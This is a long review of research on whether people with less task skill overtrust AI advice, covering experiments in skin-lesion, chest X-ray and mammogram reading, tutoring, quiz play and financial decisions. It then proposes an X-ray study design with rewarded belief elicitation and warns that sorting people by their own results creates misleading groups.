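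Careless answering could produce this pattern. People who click at random will do badly on a knowledge test and will also seem to use unusual AI tools. For each of the four less common kinds, between 65% and 78% of people had never used it, and a random answer will usually be something other than "never". Random answers about writing assistants will stand out less, since other people's answers were spread across the whole scale. Random clicking could also contribute to the reversal between tasks, because it moves average preferences toward the middle of the scale, raising the preference for AI where most people prefer a human and lowering it where most prefer an AI. Tully and colleagues screened out people who failed attention checks in several of the studies, which limits this problem but probably doesn't remove it. Careless answering also can't explain their comparison of 27 countries,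 where receptivity was lower in countries with more AI expertise, though that comparison doesn't show which people within a country were receptive.

### Teaching people about AI

Surveys cannot show whether learning about AI changes how people treat its answers, because people who know more about AI differ in many other ways. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, came closer in a study of 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six had attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work, why they make mistakes, and how to write questions and check answers. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out information it needed.

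Pupils who had attended the workshop used 52% of the incomplete questions as written, compared with 67% for the other pupils. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more, as they should, on whether the question had been complete. The attitudes to AI and thinking habits that pupils reported beforehand did not reliably predict how they behaved.

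The workshop group also used slightly fewer of the complete questions, 74% against 79%. The data do not clearly show that the workshop had a larger effect on the use of bad suggestions, so it may have made pupils somewhat more suspicious of every suggestion. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test, so the tested groups may have differed before the workshop. The workshop also combined facts about AI with practice in checking its answers, so a pupil could have learned to ask a second question without understanding any better how a chatbot works.

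## Task expertise and the acceptance of wrong AI advice

People who know a subject can catch an AI's mistakes in it even if they know nothing about AI. A dermatologist who has examined thousands of moles can recognize a wrong diagnosis without understanding the neural network that produced it. Medical images are a good way to test whether less skilled people accept more wrong advice, because researchers can show beginners and specialists the same image with the same wrong suggestion.

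In most of these experiments, less skilled people gave more wrong answers when the AI was wrong. But they also make more mistakes without AI, so a high error rate after bad advice does not by itself show that they trusted the advice more.

### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

In 2020, Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and their colleagues published an experiment with 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatology trainees. Participants sorted pictures of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with help from an image-recognition program that was right about 80% of the time. When the program listed the probability of each diagnosis, participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

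Less experienced participants gained more, but experience explained only about 3% of the variation in gains between people (correlation −0.18, 95% range −0.28 to −0.07). The least experienced group changed their diagnosis 26% of the time, and experts 15%. Beginners had more mistakes to correct, so this difference does not show that they were too trusting.

A better sign of overtrust is that the least experienced participants tended to accept AI answers that contradicted their own, even when they had seemed confident in their original answers. Experts who seemed confident were usually right, and the AI did not improve their accuracy. However, Tschandl and colleagues inferred confidence from how quickly people answered, and a beginner may answer quickly out of carelessness.

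For 155 of the participants, the researchers also made the program faulty by replacing every correct top diagnosis with a random wrong one. The median participant had gained 9.5 percentage points in accuracy with the normal program but lost 6.3 with the faulty one. Everyone had first answered alone, so this loss doesn't include mistakes they would have made without the AI. Every experience group was vulnerable, but the most experienced group had only 14 people, too few to show whether they lost less than beginners did.

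*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

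On the two cases with wrong advice, 42% of the less specialized doctors got both wrong, compared with 28% of the radiologists. The 95% confidence interval for this 14-point difference is about 3 to 26 points. Both cases were answered correctly by 17% of the less specialized doctors and 28% of the radiologists.

Gaube and colleagues describe the doctors who got both cases wrong as susceptible to bad advice. But nobody in the study read the X-rays without advice, so some of these doctors might have made the same mistakes alone. The published figures imply that the radiologists were about 13 points more accurate than the other doctors after wrong advice and about 15 points more accurate after right advice. We would expect similar gaps if the radiologists were better at reading X-rays and both groups gave the advice equal weight.

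### Mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, gives the clearest sign that expertise helps people notice an AI's mistakes. In its experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for all ten mammograms in a training set, then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

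The table shows how often doctors in the two radiology studies were right. The chest X-ray figures combine the shares that Gaube and colleagues published.

| Study | Group | Right after right advice | Right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Radiologists | about 90% | about 50% |
| Chest X-rays | Other doctors | about 75% | about 38% |
| Mammograms | Very experienced | 82% | 46% |
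| Mammograms | Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Mammograms | Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |

After correct AI suggestions, the three groups of mammogram readers did about equally well. After incorrect ones, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced readers. The very experienced readers seem to have rejected more incorrect suggestions without rejecting more correct ones. The inexperienced readers' results are close to what they would have been if they had accepted four out of five suggestions, whether correct or not.

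Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between inexperienced and more experienced readers, at least when the AI's suggestion was too high on the scale. For those cases, Dratsch and colleagues calculated how far each group's ratings leaned toward the AI's. The score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The inexperienced group's score differed from each of the others (p = 0.044 and p = 0.009).

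But the experiment does not show that the inexperienced readers followed the AI too much overall, because they would have done better by copying its every suggestion. Someone who did that would have rated 28 of the 40 mammograms correctly, or 70%. The inexperienced readers averaged about 62%, and the very experienced readers about 71%.

According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings done without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard for beginners anyway. After ten right suggestions in a row, readers also had good reason to expect the AI to be right more than 70% of the time.

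Even very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. One possible reason is that a suggestion changes where people look, and skill at recognizing tumors is of little use to readers who have stopped searching for them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another study, in which the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, and readers spent less time looking at the cancers.

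### Who gains from AI

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists doing 15 diagnostic tasks on chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who gained from AI, and radiologists who performed worse alone did not consistently gain more. Whether the AI was right strongly affected the results. These findings conflict with a popular summary of this research, that AI helps the weakest most. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a commentary on skin cancer diagnosis, describes Tschandl and colleagues' experiment this way.

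Yu and colleagues took a precaution against regression toward the mean, which can make AI seem to help weak performers most even when it helps everyone equally. Suppose a researcher measures how well people read X-rays alone, gives them an AI, and measures them again on new cases. Then:

measured gain = AI's real help + luck with the AI − luck without it

As in the Dunning-Kruger studies, low scorers in the first round had worse luck than average. When their luck improves in the second round, the researcher will count their higher scores as a gain from AI.

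For example, suppose the AI adds exactly 5 points to everyone's accuracy, and the first round has a reliability of 0.7. A radiologist who scores 10 points below average when working alone is typically only 7 points below average in skill, and the other 3 points are bad luck. With the AI, she will improve by 8 points on average, while a radiologist who scores 10 points above average alone will improve by an average of only 2. Although the AI helped both equally, the researcher could report that it helped the weaker radiologist four times as much as the stronger one.

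Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each person's skill on one set of cases and her gain on another, so that bad luck on the first set had no effect on the gain. In the example, both radiologists would then gain 5 points on average. But as with Krueger and Mueller's second test, sorting people by a noisy measure of skill makes any real link between skill and gain look weaker than it is.

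Another safeguard is to group people by something outside the experiment. Tschandl and colleagues used years of experience, so luck on the test cannot explain their correlation of −0.18. That correlation is also too weak for experience to predict well who gains from AI, so their result conflicts with Yu and colleagues' less than the popular summary suggests. A later skin cancer study, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, sorted 41 readers by their first scores on an online platform's introductory levels. This also keeps luck on the main test from affecting the grouping, but it left only 11 people in the lowest group and 9 in the highest.

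Strong performers may also gain less because they have little room to improve. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. The radiologists were already so accurate on most cases that good advice could not help them much. Both groups were smaller than the planned 128 people, and the researchers analyzed only six cases, so they could also have missed small differences between the groups.

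Even if AI helps the weakest performers most, that would not show whom it misleads most. Suppose two people copy every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone gains 20 percentage points, and someone who is right 78% of the time gains 2, although both accept the same advice. The same problem affects *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of how AI changes clinicians' diagnoses. If it showed that less experienced doctors gain more, the explanation could be greater trust, more room to improve or better use of the advice. To measure how often people accept wrong advice, a meta-analysis would have to pool only the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

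### Tutors who were no better at the task

*AI Knows Best?*, the 2025 comparison of 47 trained tutors with 48 online workers who had never tutored, includes a baseline without AI, which the radiology experiments lack. After a short lesson on praising students, participants judged whether tutors' replies to a student were examples of effective praise. Each participant did 20 tasks without AI and 20 with each of four versions of an AI's advice. Each set with AI included four wrong suggestions, none in the first five tasks.

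The table averages the results for the four versions.

| | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Accuracy with AI | 72% | 76% |
| Mistakes where the AI was wrong, without seeing its advice | 52% | 54% |
| Mistakes where the AI was wrong, after seeing its advice | 70% | 80% |
| Mistakes where the AI was right, without seeing its advice | 25% | 22% |
| Mistakes where the AI was right, after seeing its advice | 18% | 11% |

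Without advice, tutors made mistakes on 52% of the questions that the AI got wrong, because those questions also confused people. Seeing the advice raised the error rate on these questions by 18 percentage points for tutors and 26 for online workers. The advice therefore misled online workers about 8 points more, though this estimate is uncertain. When the AI gave a verdict without an explanation, online workers' error rate on these questions was 9.5 points higher than tutors', with a 95% range from about 1 to 18 points.

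Each question had only two possible answers, so the table also shows how often people agreed with the AI. Tutors agreed with 82% of its right suggestions and 70% of its wrong ones. Online workers agreed with more of both, 89% and 80%, and were about as good as tutors at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the online workers. The AI was right 80% of the time and neither group scored much above 70% alone, so both would have done better by accepting all its advice. By resisting its advice, the tutors avoided some of its mistakes but lost more right answers than they saved. AI may have helped the online workers more overall, but the difference between the two groups' gains could easily be due to chance.

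Like the West Point cadets and the public, the tutors and online workers also differed in other ways. The tutors were 22 years old on average and the online workers 39, and the online workers may have been more used to studies in which people judge short texts. The comparison shows how people with and without tutoring experience treated the AI, but we can learn little from it about the effect of skill, because the groups were equally good at the task.

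### Quiz players

*AI, Take the Wheel* studied 23 experienced quiz players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows. They formed nine teams, which chose AI teammates from 16 systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On bonus questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers and explanations from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. The study recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

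The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time, so the players were doing much more than copying. When their first answer was right, they switched to an AI's wrong answer only 1.7% of the time, about ten times in all. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one.

The 1.7% understates how easily the players could be misled, because it includes cases in which the AIs were also right. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a right one more than 10% of the time. An AI that agreed with a team could also stop the team from correcting a mistake. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch to it 64.5% of the time.

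Teams that were better at quizzes were not reliably better at using AI. One strong team ignored too much good advice, one weak team accepted too much bad advice, and teams in the middle had the best balance. This fits the common belief that experts trust AI too little and novices trust it too much, but there were only nine teams, and even the weakest consisted of experienced players. Practice with these particular AIs seems to have helped. When the AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

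### Believing the AI and following it

People who follow an AI more do not necessarily think more highly of it. In their 2026 experiment on financial decisions, Wolczynski and colleagues measured people's confidence in their own answers and in the AI's recommendations. They classed the 115 people who rated their own financial skills in the top 30% as experts, and the other 340 as non-experts. Each decision had two sound answers, and the AI always recommended one of them. The table covers the last two of eight decisions, for participants whose AI gave advice every time.

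| | Self-rated experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55 | 158 |
| First answer was sound | 65% | 61% |
| Confidence in own first answer (0 to 100) | 70 | 47 |
| Confidence in the AI's recommendation (0 to 100) | 78 | 69 |
| Switched to the AI's recommendation | 38% | 73% |
| Final answer was sound | 78% | 90% |

The self-rated experts were more confident in the AI's advice than the non-experts but followed it about half as often, probably because they were also more confident in their own answers. On average, they rated their confidence in the AI's advice only 8 points higher than their confidence in their own answers, while the non-experts rated it 22 points higher. A researcher who recorded only how often people switched to the AI's answer might conclude that the non-experts trusted the AI more, although they gave it lower ratings.

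The experts may have given high ratings on every scale, as people who rate their own AI literacy highly may also do, so their higher reported confidence in the AI is weak evidence that they believed it more. Their behavior is still hard to explain by greater distrust of the AI. The experiment also can't show that non-experts accept bad advice too readily, because none of the advice was bad.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a similar gap between following an AI's advice and believing it. They asked 240 people who had invested in stocks to rank three disguised drug companies as long-term investments. Participants then talked with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance, and ranked the companies again. Of the 152 who called themselves beginners or intermediate investors, 52% changed their ranking, compared with 39% of the 88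 who called themselves advanced or expert. This 13-point difference has a 95% range of just above 0 to 26 points, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The less and more experienced investors both rated the correctness of the AI's ranking at 5.4 out of 7 on average. The less experienced investors trusted the AI's performance slightly less (5.2 against 5.5), though this difference could be due to chance. But they said the AI had influenced them more, and that difference remained significant after the correction. They may have changed their minds more because they had weaker opinions to begin with. The companies had no objectively correct ranking, so moving toward the AI's ranking was not a mistake.

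Gaube and colleagues asked doctors to rate the quality of each piece of advice. Radiologists rated wrong advice 1.0 point lower than right advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower. The standard errors were about 0.12, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence in these studies that less specialized people find wrong advice more believable. But the ratings reflect how well doctors judged particular diagnoses, and someone can be bad at that while knowing exactly how often an AI errs.

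The radiologists also rated advice 0.5 points lower when they thought it came from an AI. For the other doctors, the difference was 0.2 points and not statistically significant. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists were averse to AI. But with standard errors of about 0.15, the two estimates are close enough that the groups may have been equally averse. The label did not significantly change the accuracy of either group, so a low opinion of AI did not protect the doctors from its mistakes.

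### Do experts reject good advice?

The best-known evidence that experts ignore good advice from machines comes from a study that predates today's chatbots, *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). Logg, Minson and Moore compared laypeople with professionals who regularly make forecasts. The professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than the laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. But they also gave little weight to advice from other people, so the study is not strong evidence that they distrust algorithms in particular.

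In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, self-rated experts also lost accuracy by ignoring advice. They started with slightly more sound answers than the non-experts but ended with fewer, because they corrected only a little over a third of their unsound answers, while the non-experts corrected about three quarters. The tutors also rejected more correct advice than the online workers did. In both studies, the supposed experts were little or no better at the task without advice, so people may reject good advice simply because they think of themselves as experts.

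Experts' tendency to reject sound advice may depend on how often the AI gives it. Wolczynski and colleagues told some participants that their AI would give advice only when it would be valuable, and it gave none on two of the eight decisions. In the last two decisions, self-rated experts in this group accepted 53% of its recommendations, compared with 38% for experts whose AI always gave advice. Non-experts accepted 68% from the selective AI and 73% from the other. The gap between experts and non-experts was therefore 15 points with the selective AI, compared with 35 with the other, although all the advice was sound in both groups.

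Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the change among experts mainly to reduced mental effort. Experts with the selective AI reported less difficulty in judging its advice, at 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. But by the study's estimate, this reduction explains only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which experts' acceptance rose, so most of the rise must have another cause. Experts may have taken the AI's silences as a sign that it gave advice only when it was likely to be right, although they did not report significantly more confidence in its advice.

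Doctors with proven skill show less sign of rejecting correct AI advice. When the AI was right, very experienced mammogram readers did at least as well as beginners, and radiologists did better than other doctors on chest X-rays. These results do not rule out stubbornness, because a skilled doctor can ignore the AI and still reach the right diagnosis. Ignoring correct advice therefore reduces her accuracy less. The confident experts in Tschandl and colleagues' study were already right so often that the AI could hardly help them.

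The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's 2026 experiment often rejected good AI advice when their trust was low. But the experiment cannot show whether experts do this more than laypeople, because the laypeople did a different task.

### How well the studies test the belief about novices

To show that task novices overtrust AI, a study must measure skill independently of the answers people give with the AI's help, control when the AI is wrong, and measure how often people expect it to be right. Dratsch and colleagues come closest to doing all three, since they also asked readers how accurate they thought the AI was, but their abstract does not compare the three groups' answers.

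| Study | Independent measure of skill | Controlled AI errors | Measured beliefs about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues | Partly (years of experience) | Yes | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | Partly (medical specialty) | Yes (2 of 8 cases) | Partly (quality of each suggestion) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Partly (level of experience) | Yes (12 of 40 cases) | Yes (perceived accuracy) |
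| Yu and colleagues | Yes (separate cases) | No (the AI's own errors) | No |
| *AI Knows Best?* | Yes (tasks without AI) | Yes (4 of 20 tasks) | No |
| *AI, Take the Wheel* | Partly (first answers to the same questions) | No (the AIs' own errors) | Partly (choice of AI teammates) |
| Rahman and colleagues | No (self-rated) | No (no right answer) | Partly (correctness of one ranking, general trust) |
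| Wolczynski and colleagues | No (self-rated) | No (advice always sound) | Partly (confidence in each recommendation) |

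## How to design a study that would show novice overtrust

A single experiment could measure skill separately, control when the AI is wrong and record what people believe about the AI. Suppose doctors decide from chest X-rays whether each patient has a collapsed lung, and CT scans have already established the right answers. A yes-or-no question keeps the arithmetic simple, because when a doctor and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right.

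### The participants and their skill

The researchers recruit 120 first-year radiology trainees and 120 specialists who have been certified for at least five years. They define the groups in advance so that a doctor's luck in the experiment can't affect which group she is in. Finding 120 specialists is hard but possible, since the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues had 138 radiologists. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested people's use of AI advice about cars, excluded professional car dealers and appraisers because they might have scored too close to the maximum. A study comparing novices with experts can't exclude the experts, so to avoid the same problem it has to use X-rays that specialists sometimes get wrong.

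Training does not guarantee skill (the tutors did no better than untrained online workers), so every doctor takes two tests of 40 X-rays without any advice. One test would be too noisy, because a doctor who is right 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere between 62% and 88% on it. With two tests, the researchers can use one to correct for luck in the other, as Feld and colleagues did with exam grades. The tests are a week apart, because a doctor who was tired or ill would do badly on both if she took them on the same day.

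The doctors also rate their confidence in their answers, since two equally skilled people may use the same AI differently if one is more confident in her own ability. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found some evidence of this in data from 227 radiologists. Much like Yu and colleagues, he measured skill and the gain from AI on different cases. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from AI. The difference was only about half a percentage point of accuracy for each standard deviation in calibration, and it was not statistically significant under some other measures of calibration.

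### From the first answer to the last

The main part of the study has two sittings of 64 X-rays each. In one sitting the advice comes from an AI, and in the other from "an experienced radiologist". A coin toss decides which comes first. For each X-ray, the doctor:

1. answers yes or no and says how sure she is
2. sees the adviser's answer
3. estimates the chance that the adviser is right
4. gives her final answer

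Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's might make them more careful than usual. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians and final-year medical students who classified heart sounds with an AI's help. Half of them answered first. This did not improve their accuracy overall, and in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Recording a first answer doesn't seem to protect people from bad advice, although groups of 24 are too small to rule out a modest effect.

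Both advisers are right on 48 of the 64 X-rays, or 75%, for trainees and specialists alike. For each doctor, a computer randomly chooses which 16 X-rays come with wrong advice. Every X-ray appears with right advice for some doctors and wrong advice for others, so the researchers can separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the X-ray. They can't do this with an AI's own errors, which tend to fall on questions that people also find hard.

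Half of the X-rays are easy and half are hard, based on how often other trainees got them right in a pilot test. Jones and colleagues ran a similar pilot before their chatbot experiments. Ninety students answered the 30 questions alone, and the share who were right ranged from 19% to 88% across questions. In the X-ray study, each adviser is wrong on eight easy X-rays and eight hard ones. A trainee should be able to catch most of the mistakes on the easy X-rays, so she loses accuracy if she always follows the AI. If always following it were her best choice, overtrust would not lower her accuracy, and researchers could not detect it from her decisions.

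The order of the X-rays has to be random too, because noticing a mistake may make people more suspicious for a while. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked AI agents' work, some of which contained hidden defects. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible AI failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task the AI had done correctly came in between. The numbers are small, but an effect like this could look like a difference in trust if trainees happened to see the obvious errors early and specialists saw them late.

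Including a human adviser lets the researchers test whether trainees trust AI in particular or defer to anyone who gives them advice. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. But the chatbots may have argued better, since the human advisers were other participants arguing in their own words, and one of them defended a correct answer with mistaken reasoning. In the X-ray study, both advisers say only "yes" or "no" and are equally accurate, so only the label differs. The researchers have to invent some of the wrong advice, so they warn participants beforehand that the study involves deception and explain it afterward, as Jones and colleagues did.

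Doctors don't learn the right answers during the two sittings, because that would teach both groups how accurate the adviser is. They do need some evidence of its accuracy at the start. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call people's decisions biased only if those people had enough information to work out the best decision. Of 39 studies that reported flaws in people's judgment when making AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

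Before each session, the researchers show the doctors 20 example X-rays with the adviser's answers and the right ones. The adviser is right on 15 of them. A doctor who started out thinking every level of accuracy was equally likely should conclude that the adviser is right about 73% of the time, or (15 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2). Schlicker and colleagues instead told physicians that their AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but it was right on only 90% of cases in the first block and got steadily worse. Physicians who expected too much of that AI may only have believed the 96% figure they were given.

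### Paying for honest estimates

The researcher asks the most important question before the first X-ray and again after the last. She tells the doctor that a computer will pick one of the sitting's 64 X-rays at random, and asks for the chance that the adviser is right about it. Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends asking about one random case instead of asking how often something happens. A person asked for a frequency may think several are possible, and the researcher can't tell whether the answer is the most likely one, the average or something else.

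To encourage honest answers, the researchers offer a bonus. Under a method called the binarized scoring rule, a person who states a chance of q wins the bonus with these probabilities:

chance of winning if the adviser is right = 1 − (1 − q)²

chance of winning if the adviser is wrong = 1 − q²

Suppose a doctor really believes the AI has an 80% chance of being right. The table shows her chance of winning for different answers.

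| Stated chance | If the AI is right | If the AI is wrong | Overall, given her true belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A participant has the best chance of winning if she reports her true belief. If she believes p but answers q, her chance falls by (q − p)². An error of 10 percentage points lowers it by only one percentage point, so she gains little by being exact.

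Explaining the payment rule in detail can also distort people's answers. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the true probability of an event and then asked them to report it. Many students who saw their winning chances in detail moved their answers toward 50%. Students who didn't see these details gave far fewer false answers and didn't shift toward 50%. The researchers then repeated a well-known study in which men were more overconfident than women, and found the difference again only when they left out the payment details. Explaining the rule to doctors could similarly hide a real difference between trainees and specialists.

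Kovach and colleagues avoided this in their experiment on guessing people's ages. They told participants only that honest answers gave them the best chance of a bonus, and offered the details at the end. They also paid for one randomly chosen answer, so people couldn't offset a risky answer with a safe one. The X-ray study can copy both choices.

Payment may not help. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared two payment rules with simply asking and found that the rules took considerably more mental effort. According to the research center's summary, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the rules' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, an earlier comparison by Burdea and Woon, found that a flat fee took the least time. The researchers could settle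 this for their own study by paying a random half of the doctors in a pilot and checking whether the two halves' answers differ.

### Three outcomes

Overtrust is a belief, so the main outcome compares a belief with the truth:

belief error = stated chance that the adviser is right − the adviser's accuracy

If the AI is right 75% of the time, a trainee who gives it a 90% chance of being right has a belief error of +15 points. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of when workers rely on AI, also defines overestimation as believing the chance of success is higher than it is. In the proposed study, the researchers average each doctor's estimates of the AI's overall accuracy from before and after the sitting. They don't use her estimates for single X-rays for this measure, because those also depend on how confident she is in her own answer. A trainee who is wrongly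 sure that a lung has collapsed will doubt an AI that disagrees, even if she overrates the AI in general.

The estimates for single X-rays serve to measure how well a doctor tells right advice from wrong:

discrimination = chance that a random piece of right advice gets a higher estimate than a random piece of wrong advice, counting ties as half

This is the same area under the curve that researchers use for people's confidence in their own answers. A doctor who can't tell right advice from wrong will average 0.5, but with 48 right answers and 16 wrong ones, her score will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The measure is therefore better for comparing groups than individuals. Specialists should score higher because they read X-rays better, so a low score among trainees would not show that they overtrust AI.

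The third outcome is the cost of using advice badly:

accuracy lost = accuracy under the best policy − final accuracy

Suppose trainees working alone are right on 90% of easy X-rays and 60% of hard ones, while specialists are right on 98% and 80%. The AI is right on 75% of each kind. A trainee does best by keeping her own answers on the easy X-rays and taking the AI's on the hard ones, which makes her right on 82.5% overall. A specialist does best by keeping all her own answers, which makes her right on 89%.

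The researchers work out each doctor's best policy from her earlier unaided tests. If they used her first answers from the main sittings instead, they might pick a policy that did better only by luck. They report the loss in percentage points. Guo and colleagues divide the loss by the gain from ideal teamwork, but these specialists do best alone, so that would mean dividing by zero.

False beliefs are only one reason for losing accuracy. A doctor may believe that the AI is probably wrong and follow it anyway, perhaps because she doesn't want the responsibility. The researchers can separate the two by working out how she would have done if she had followed the adviser whenever she gave it more than a 50% chance of being right:

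loss from beliefs = accuracy under the best policy − accuracy if she had acted on her estimates

loss from actions = accuracy if she had acted on her estimates − final accuracy

Suppose the best policy would score 82.5%, a participant would score 79% by following her own estimates, and she actually scores 77%. She then lost 3.5 points because her estimates were wrong and 2 points because she didn't follow them.

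The X-ray study records both the wrong advice that people accept and the good advice that they reject, since both lower final accuracy. In their review, Raees and Papangelis found 13 experiments that measured overreliance as a separate outcome but only 8 that measured underreliance.

### What each explanation predicts

There are four possible explanations for the belief that novices trust AI too much. The table shows what each predicts for the sitting with the AI, using the accuracies above. The predictions assume that doctors know how good they are at easy and hard X-rays and, except under "Artifact only", follow their own judgment or the AI's, whichever they believe is more accurate. Wrong-advice acceptance covers only cases where the doctor's first answer was right.

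| Explanation | Group | Belief error | Wrong-advice acceptance | Accuracy lost through beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact only | Trainees | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Artifact only | Specialists | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Equal optimism | Trainees | +10 | 40% | 0 |
| Equal optimism | Specialists | +10 | 45% | 2.5 points |
| Rational reliance | Trainees | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Rational reliance | Specialists | 0 | 0% | 0 |
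| Novice overtrust | Trainees | +20 | 100% | 7.5 points |
| Novice overtrust | Specialists | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If the pattern is only an artifact, trainees and specialists will judge the AI equally well and accept its advice equally often, and a difference will appear only when researchers sort people by their results. If both groups are equally optimistic about AI, the optimism will hurt only the specialists, who will wrongly think the AI reads hard X-rays better than they do. Trainees would be right to follow it on those X-rays anyway.

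Rational reliance and novice overtrust both predict that trainees will accept more wrong advice than specialists, the result most existing studies report. Only the belief error and the lost accuracy can distinguish these explanations. The belief error is more sensitive, because a trainee who estimates the AI's accuracy at 85% overtrusts it by 10 points but still makes the best choice on every X-ray. Her decisions change only when she thinks the AI is right more than 90% of the time, which is how often she is right on easy X-rays.

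Real doctors won't follow such sharp rules, so the actual differences will be smaller than those in the table. More than one explanation can also be true at once. For example, trainees and specialists might both overrate the AI, but trainees by more.

### Why people's results cannot define the groups

Classifying the people with the worst final scores as novices can lead to badly wrong conclusions, though it takes less work than using credentials and separate tests. Recent research on children's learning illustrates the problem. A 2007 study asked children to predict how many words they would remember from a list, then tested them on several lists. The most overconfident children improved more, or declined less, than the others. Researchers took this as a sign that overconfidence helps children learn.

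Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children’s Learning?*, repeated the study with 30 children aged 6 to 8 and found the same pattern. But the two groups ended up remembering equally well. The overconfident children had merely started lower. The problem lies in how the 2007 study calculated its two measures:

overconfidence = prediction − first score

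improvement = later score − first score

A low first score raises both measured overconfidence and measured improvement. Imagine two children who normally remember six words and predict eight. One has bad luck and remembers four, so she looks overconfident by four words. The other has good luck, remembers eight and looks calibrated. On the next list they both remember six. The "overconfident" child's score has risen by two words and the "calibrated" child's has fallen by two, although they have the same ability.

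According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All*, Hu and colleagues then simulated 1,000 children under each of four sets of assumptions. Even when they assumed that overconfidence had no effect on learning, the 2007 method showed a benefit. Finally, they had 64 real children wear a headset that supposedly measured memory, and told a random half that their memory was excellent and the rest that it was poor. This changed the children's confidence but not how their recall changed over the task. When the researchers regrouped the same children by the 2007 method, overconfidence again appeared to improve learning.

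The same thing would happen in the X-ray study. Suppose 240 identical doctors are each right 75% of the time alone. When the AI contradicts them, they accept its advice 40% of the time if it is wrong and 60% if it is right. Some will accept more wrong advice than others by chance, and each right answer they give up lowers their final score by one. If the researchers sort the doctors by final score, the bottom quarter will have accepted roughly 50% of the wrong advice and the top quarter roughly 30%. That gap of 20 percentage points would look like a difference between novices and experts, even though the doctors are identical.

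### The statistical model

Each doctor answers many questions, and many doctors answer each question, so the answers are not independent. A multilevel model handles this by giving every doctor and every X-ray an adjustment of its own. It also treats skill as latent, meaning that the researchers never observe it directly and estimate it from the two unaided tests together:

log-odds of being right alone = doctor's skill − X-ray's difficulty

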